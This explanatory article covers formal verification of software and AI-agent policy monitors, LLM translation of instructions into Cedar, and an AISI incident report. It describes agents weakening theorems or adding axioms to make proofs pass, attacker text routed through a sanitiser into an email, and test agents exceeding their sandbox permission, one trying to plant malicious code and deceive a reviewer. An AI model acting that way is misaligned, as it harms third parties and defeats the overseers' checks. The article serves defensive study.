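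EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for each of 239 tests, the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a formal model of Linux. The proof assistant Rocq checked them, and the work took a few weeks.

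OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. That is about 33 lines per instruction, so AI has made proofs much cheaper to produce without making them shorter. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

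The few weeks spent on 123 libraries can't be compared directly with the 20 person-years spent on one kernel, because the proofs establish different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires. Most of Claude's proofs show only that a program doesn't crash, and a program can refund $6,000 instead of $60 without crashing. Claude did prove a stronger result for the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib, showing that it follows the published standard for its data format.

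The shop could get a stronger result from the same method, because the proofs also cover assertions. Its programmers could write a test that reads the input as a list of reservations and settlements, applies them to the ledger and asserts spent + held ≤ B after each one. A proof would then cover every list that fits in 64 MB, about four million operations at 16 bytes each. But it wouldn't cover two requests running at once. And the shop's servers probably don't use RISC-V, so the program in the proof wouldn't be the one that serves customers.

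Smaller projects now take less work too. Category Labs, a blockchain developer, proved that every transaction its system accepts can pay its fees, a property close to the spend guarantee. The proof covers a model of the system and took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The developers now expect that AI agents could do more than 95% of that work, though they haven't repeated it to check. Yao (2026) is more cautious, noting in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code is still expensive enough to be rare in production.

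A research model at Anthropic took 11 days and about 6 billion tokens to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company's newest models did in 30 hours. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean and that six checkers have accepted it.

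### How to review a proof that nobody has read

Proof checkers have already checked the 17.4 million lines, so a reviewer doesn't need to read them. But a checker confirms only that the proof establishes the theorem in the file, which may not be the theorem its author announced. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI published with its mathematical papers didn't state the theorem in the paper. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) considers formal verification mainstream but isn't reassured merely to hear that a system has been verified.

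**The AI shouldn't be able to change the theorem statement.** Otherwise, an agent that has to produce a proof can succeed by weakening the theorem. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) keeps the theorem statements in a separate directory and uses SafeVerify and Comparator to check the finished proofs against them. A person then has to review only the statements and the definitions used in them. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic compared its statement with one already in Lean's mathematical library, so the check relied on a statement the AI hadn't written.

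Lean accepts an *axiom* without proof, so an agent could declare the hard part of a theorem as an axiom. The earlier theorem about refunds had complete mediation as a premise. If an agent turned that premise into an axiom, the assumption would disappear from the theorem's statement, and the theorem would look stronger. Lean's command `#print axioms` shows added axioms and unfinished proofs. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

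**It helps to check that a proof's premises can be satisfied.** Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers deliberately supplied a false step, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). One system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is impossible and Lean accepts the false step.

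The same can happen in the ledger. If the precondition of `Reserve` required both `r > B` and `spent + held + r <= B`, no call could satisfy it, and Dafny would accept any method body. A reviewer can detect this by adding `assert false;` as the method's first line, which Dafny accepts only if the preconditions contradict each other. Calling the method with ordinary values in a verified test also exposes the problem, because Dafny would reject the call.

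A reviewer can test a specification by breaking the code on purpose. If the postcondition of `Reserve` were only `Valid()`, a method that refuses every reservation would pass. To check for this, the reviewer can replace the body with `ok := false;` and run the verifier again. Dafny rejects this version under the full postcondition but accepts it under the weak one, which shows that the weak postcondition needs more detail.

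A similar test works in TLA+, where an invariant may hold only because the described system never does anything. In the description of Ana's and Ben's refunds, the reviewer can use TLC to check the false claim that the total always stays at $430. TLC should report a sequence in which a refund succeeds. If it finds none, the description allows no successful refunds, and its proof of the $500 limit doesn't show that the limit holds when refunds succeed.

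The definitions take longer to read for a theorem about software than for most famous theorems. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines, but a theorem about a compiled program also depends on definitions of the processor, the memory and the operating system. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed Lean proofs about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, and listed the proofs' assumptions and results. Besides the usual trust in Lean, the developers had assumed that memory behaves consistently, that certain lookup tables are right, and that the mechanism connecting separately verified parts works.

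## Whether the rules say what their authors meant

In Agenra's report task, an agent may send Alice one email containing the public fields of a private report. The first policy let the agent send only text labelled Public, and only to Alice's address in the company directory. But some outside content was also labelled Public, so the agent could have sent Alice an attacker's text instead of the report's public fields. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls that agents had proposed in their trials, this policy allowed five that a guard handwritten for the task refused. No live attack had used the gap.

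The researchers then required the email body to come from Sanitize, the tool that copies the approved fields. This rule stopped all five calls, but it did not restrict Sanitize's input. In a case the researchers constructed, an agent passes attacker-written content through Sanitize and sends the result to Alice, and every check succeeds. Adding a rule that Sanitize's input must come from the tool that reads the report blocks this call and still allows all six legitimate orderings of the steps.

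The proofs correctly show that the monitor enforces the installed policy, but the monitor can't enforce a requirement that the policy's author left out.

### From plain English to a policy

Most people who decide refund limits can't write Cedar, so several systems have a language model translate their instructions into it. At AWS, a type checker and a solver send back drafts that refer to tools that don't exist, contradict themselves or allow everything.

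Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, add a second language model that compares each draft with the original instructions. This model can detect a missing rule, which the solver can't, but it can also overlook one, so a person has to review the drafts that pass. An Oracle article describes a similar design in which policy authors remain responsible for approving the rules.

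Suppose the shop's manager writes, "The agent may refund customers for their own orders, up to $100 per order and $500 a day in total." A model might return this draft:

```
permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"Refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  resource.customer == principal &&
  context.amount > 0 &&
  resource.refunded + context.amount <= 100 &&
  principal.refundedToday + context.amount <= 500
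};
```

The first three conditions are right. The last one uses `principal.refundedToday`, the amount this customer has received today, but the manager meant the total for the whole shop, which the program supplies as `context.refundedToday`. If the shop has already refunded $480 to other customers today and Ana asks for $60, the draft allows it and the day's total reaches $540. A hundred customers with one $100 refund each would cost the shop $10,000.

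This mistake passes every automatic check, as did the mistyped $1,000 limit described earlier. Tests with a single customer also give the right answers, because the two totals are then equal. An engineer could use the solver to check whether any allowed refund takes a customer above $500 in a day, and it would correctly find none. A query about `context.refundedToday` would immediately return Ana's refund, but someone first has to notice that "in total" can have two meanings.

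### How often the drafts are right

In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 results on "round-trip" generation, in which a model writes a policy that should match an existing one. They also ran a test with 200 written requirements. For each requirement, an ordinary program had compiled the correct policy from a structured specification, and a draft counted as correct only if it allowed exactly the same requests as that policy. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) gave two leading models one attempt at each of 375 requirements and checked every draft against a list of requests that it had to allow or refuse.

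| Test | Model | Correct policies |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip (2025) | Models without reasoning | 45.8% |
| Round trip (2025) | Models with reasoning | 93.7% |
| 200 requirements (2026) | GPT-6-Luna | 66.0% |
| 375 requirements (2026) | GPT-6 Astra | 33.6% |
| 375 requirements (2026) | Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% |

These percentages show that valid code is a poor sign of a correct policy. In the last test, 98% of GPT-6 Astra's drafts and all of Claude Opus 5's were valid Cedar. The tasks and the grading differ between tests, so the percentages are not evidence that models have become worse since 2025.

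Zhou and colleagues' grading may itself contain errors, because software based on a language model generated the lists of checks and people reviewed only a sample. The same kind of software produced a wrong target for about one in ten of the policies it completed in the 200-requirement test. If the lists were wrong about that often, their errors would explain only a small part of the failures.

The models' errors more often allowed too much access than too little. GPT-6 Astra failed 35.7% of the checks for excess permission and 20.3% of the checks for missing permission, while Claude Opus 5 failed 39.6% and 12.4%. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a policy that lets finance managers issue payments only during business hours, and only for approved invoices unless they are on the company network. A natural-looking draft puts the network exception in a separate rule without the business-hours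 condition, so a manager on the network can issue a payment at midnight.

Other drafts drop a condition that narrows access to particular people or cases. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports tests in Rego, another policy language. Some policies compiled without errors but enforced nothing. When a requirement depended on who owned a record, 60% of the directly generated policies lacked that condition, and 44% lacked a required condition on the record's status. For instance, access meant for "the assigned nurse" was given to any nurse.

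A draft can also be too strict. Mondl and colleagues translated an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records and replayed recorded runs through the translated rules. On tasks with no attacker, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing. The benchmark has no safety policy of its own, so its agents had little reason to follow such rules, and many of the blocks may be what the policy's text requires. Mondl and colleagues present the high block rate as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than an earlier handwritten set, which implemented 23 of the 88. But the experiment doesn't measure whether each rule is correct or whether an agent could still do its job. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers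 tend to switch off protection that gets in the way too often.

### Reviewing the meaning before the policy exists

In AutoCedar, review comes before the model writes the policy. AutoCedar splits the requirements into sentences, and a model translates each sentence into a small condition. The solver rejects conditions that are always true or can never be true. A reviewer then sees each remaining condition in plain English beside its source sentence, and approves or rejects it.

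The software calculates *floors* and *ceilings* from the approved conditions. Floors are requests that the policy must allow, and ceilings limit what it may allow. In the shop, one floor might be a $60 refund on the customer's own order when nobody has had a refund that day. A ceiling would exclude any refund that takes the shop's total above $500. The model then drafts the full policy, but it can't change the floors or ceilings. If a draft breaks a ceiling, the solver returns a request that breaks it, and the software prompts the model to tighten the policy. If the draft denies a request that a floor requires, the software prompts the model to loosen the policy.

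With the same language model, this procedure raised the share of correct policies in the 200-requirement test from 66% to 89%. It made a larger difference on requirements from three systems, for a hospital, course registration and conference management, where each method also had to write the schema. Direct generation's schemas could express 253 of 316 test requests, but its policies decided only 109 of them correctly. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270, and its policies decided 268 correctly.

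AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 policies, and all 197 passed every check against their floors and ceilings. Nineteen of them were still wrong because their floors or ceilings were wrong. In 16 of the 19, a floor required the policy to allow requests that it should have refused. The solver checked the policies only against these floors and ceilings, so more solving wouldn't have found the errors. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the system with human reviewers, so we don't know how many of these errors reviewers would catch.

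Some misreadings start even earlier, in the schema. In Vatsa and colleagues' example, a musician shares an album and writes that band members may download it, meaning members of her own band. If the schema gives each user only a role such as "band member", members of any band can download the album. Every later check uses the same schema, so none can detect the error.

A sentence can also be logically ambiguous. "The producer may also download any track" could mean that the producer can download tracks as well as band members, or that a band member must also be the producer to download them. It can also be unclear whether a list of permitted cases is complete. AutoCedar then prompts the reviewer to decide, because a solver can work out the consequences of either reading but can't determine which one was intended.

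*Trident* (2026) gives the model less room for such mistakes. People write policy templates in advance, and the model may only select and narrow them. In the shop, it could choose a refund template with a $100 limit and lower the limit to $50, but couldn't raise it. Even a bad choice can't permit more than the templates do. People still have to set the right limits in the templates and foresee which templates the agent will need.

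### When the permission is wider than the task

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to deal with a permission that allowed more than it intended. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. The agents worked in a sandbox with access to the open internet, which AISI had granted so they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

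No agent broke out of the sandbox. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes the failure as agents being able to do more than they were meant to be allowed to do. They were supposed to use the internet connection only for downloads, but the set-up didn't limit them to that, and they weren't instructed to avoid other uses. A monitor whose only network rule was "the agent may use the internet" would have allowed all 19 actions, and a proof that it enforced that rule would have been valid.

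The permission was only one cause. AISI had also switched off the model providers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. In some runs, an error in the task description led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the intended limits. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

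AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. A permission can therefore become too broad without anyone changing it. AISI now requires a specific reason for each grant of internet access, and is adding finer network controls to these exercises and monitoring that can block actions during a run. A list of permitted websites wouldn't be enough, since a site that offers tools for download may also accept messages and code.

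### Does proof give false confidence?

These cases give critics of formal verification a strong objection. Deciding what the rules should be is the hard part, and a proof begins only after that. A manager who sees the word "verified" may then stop checking. Nineteen of AutoCedar's policies were wrong but had a certificate, and a busy team would probably have released them. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents a rule-based monitor for agents' tools, similarly notes that a deterministic rule gives the same answer every time, but not necessarily the correct one.

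Defenders reply that people can question, compare and correct a written rule. The manager who wonders about Ana's refund can get a definite answer for any possible request, and after a correction the solver can show exactly which decisions changed. An instruction in a prompt has the same ambiguities, but nobody can list everything a model might do in response to it. Giving up on proof would not solve the specification problem, and it would make specification errors harder to find.

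Experiments support part of this reply. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model to write Cedar, and it got 42.9% of policies right on the first attempt. When they told it only that a draft had failed, a second attempt raised this to 45.3%. The figure rose to 64% when they gave it the failed checks and any example requests the solver had found that the draft decided wrongly. AutoCedar can also limit a correction to one condition, because it records which sentence each condition came from. If the musician decides that "the producer" means only this album's producer, the model rewrites that condition and the others keep their approval. The software then checks the new policy against all the floors and ceilings again.

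In the experiment, the model could use the failed checks because correct checks already existed. In practice somebody has to write them, and a model that misread "in total" in the rule may misread it again in the check. It is safer to have a different person write the checks from the original instructions, without seeing the draft. *ToolGuardian* recommends independently written scenarios, along with tests that alter a rule to see whether the checks detect the change. *ActGov* (2026) uses records of ordinary work to find rules that are too strict and records of successful attacks to find missing ones. An attack reveals a missing rule only after it has succeeded once, though a shop can learn from attacks on other people's systems.

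AISI's case is harder for the defenders. A solver could have confirmed that the agents could message strangers, but AISI already knew that the internet access was open. It hadn't expected the agents to use it that way. A query is much less help to someone who hasn't thought of the danger than to someone who, like the shop's manager, knows what they want but has written it badly.

A proof can't show that the rules match what their authors intended, and a team that reviews its policy less carefully because of one may end up worse off. The proof is still useful because, once the monitor is known to enforce its rules, reviewers can concentrate on a page of policy instead of on everything the model might do. That is a much smaller job, but judging by the accuracy figures, it still seems too hard to leave to a model alone.

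The objection is also weaker for spending limits than for access rules. The manager's mistake about the daily total would have cost at most $500 if the shop had used the prepaid account described earlier, because the bank's limit doesn't depend on how anyone reads "in total". An access rule such as "use the internet only for what the task needs" has no comparable safeguard, because someone still has to list what the task needs.
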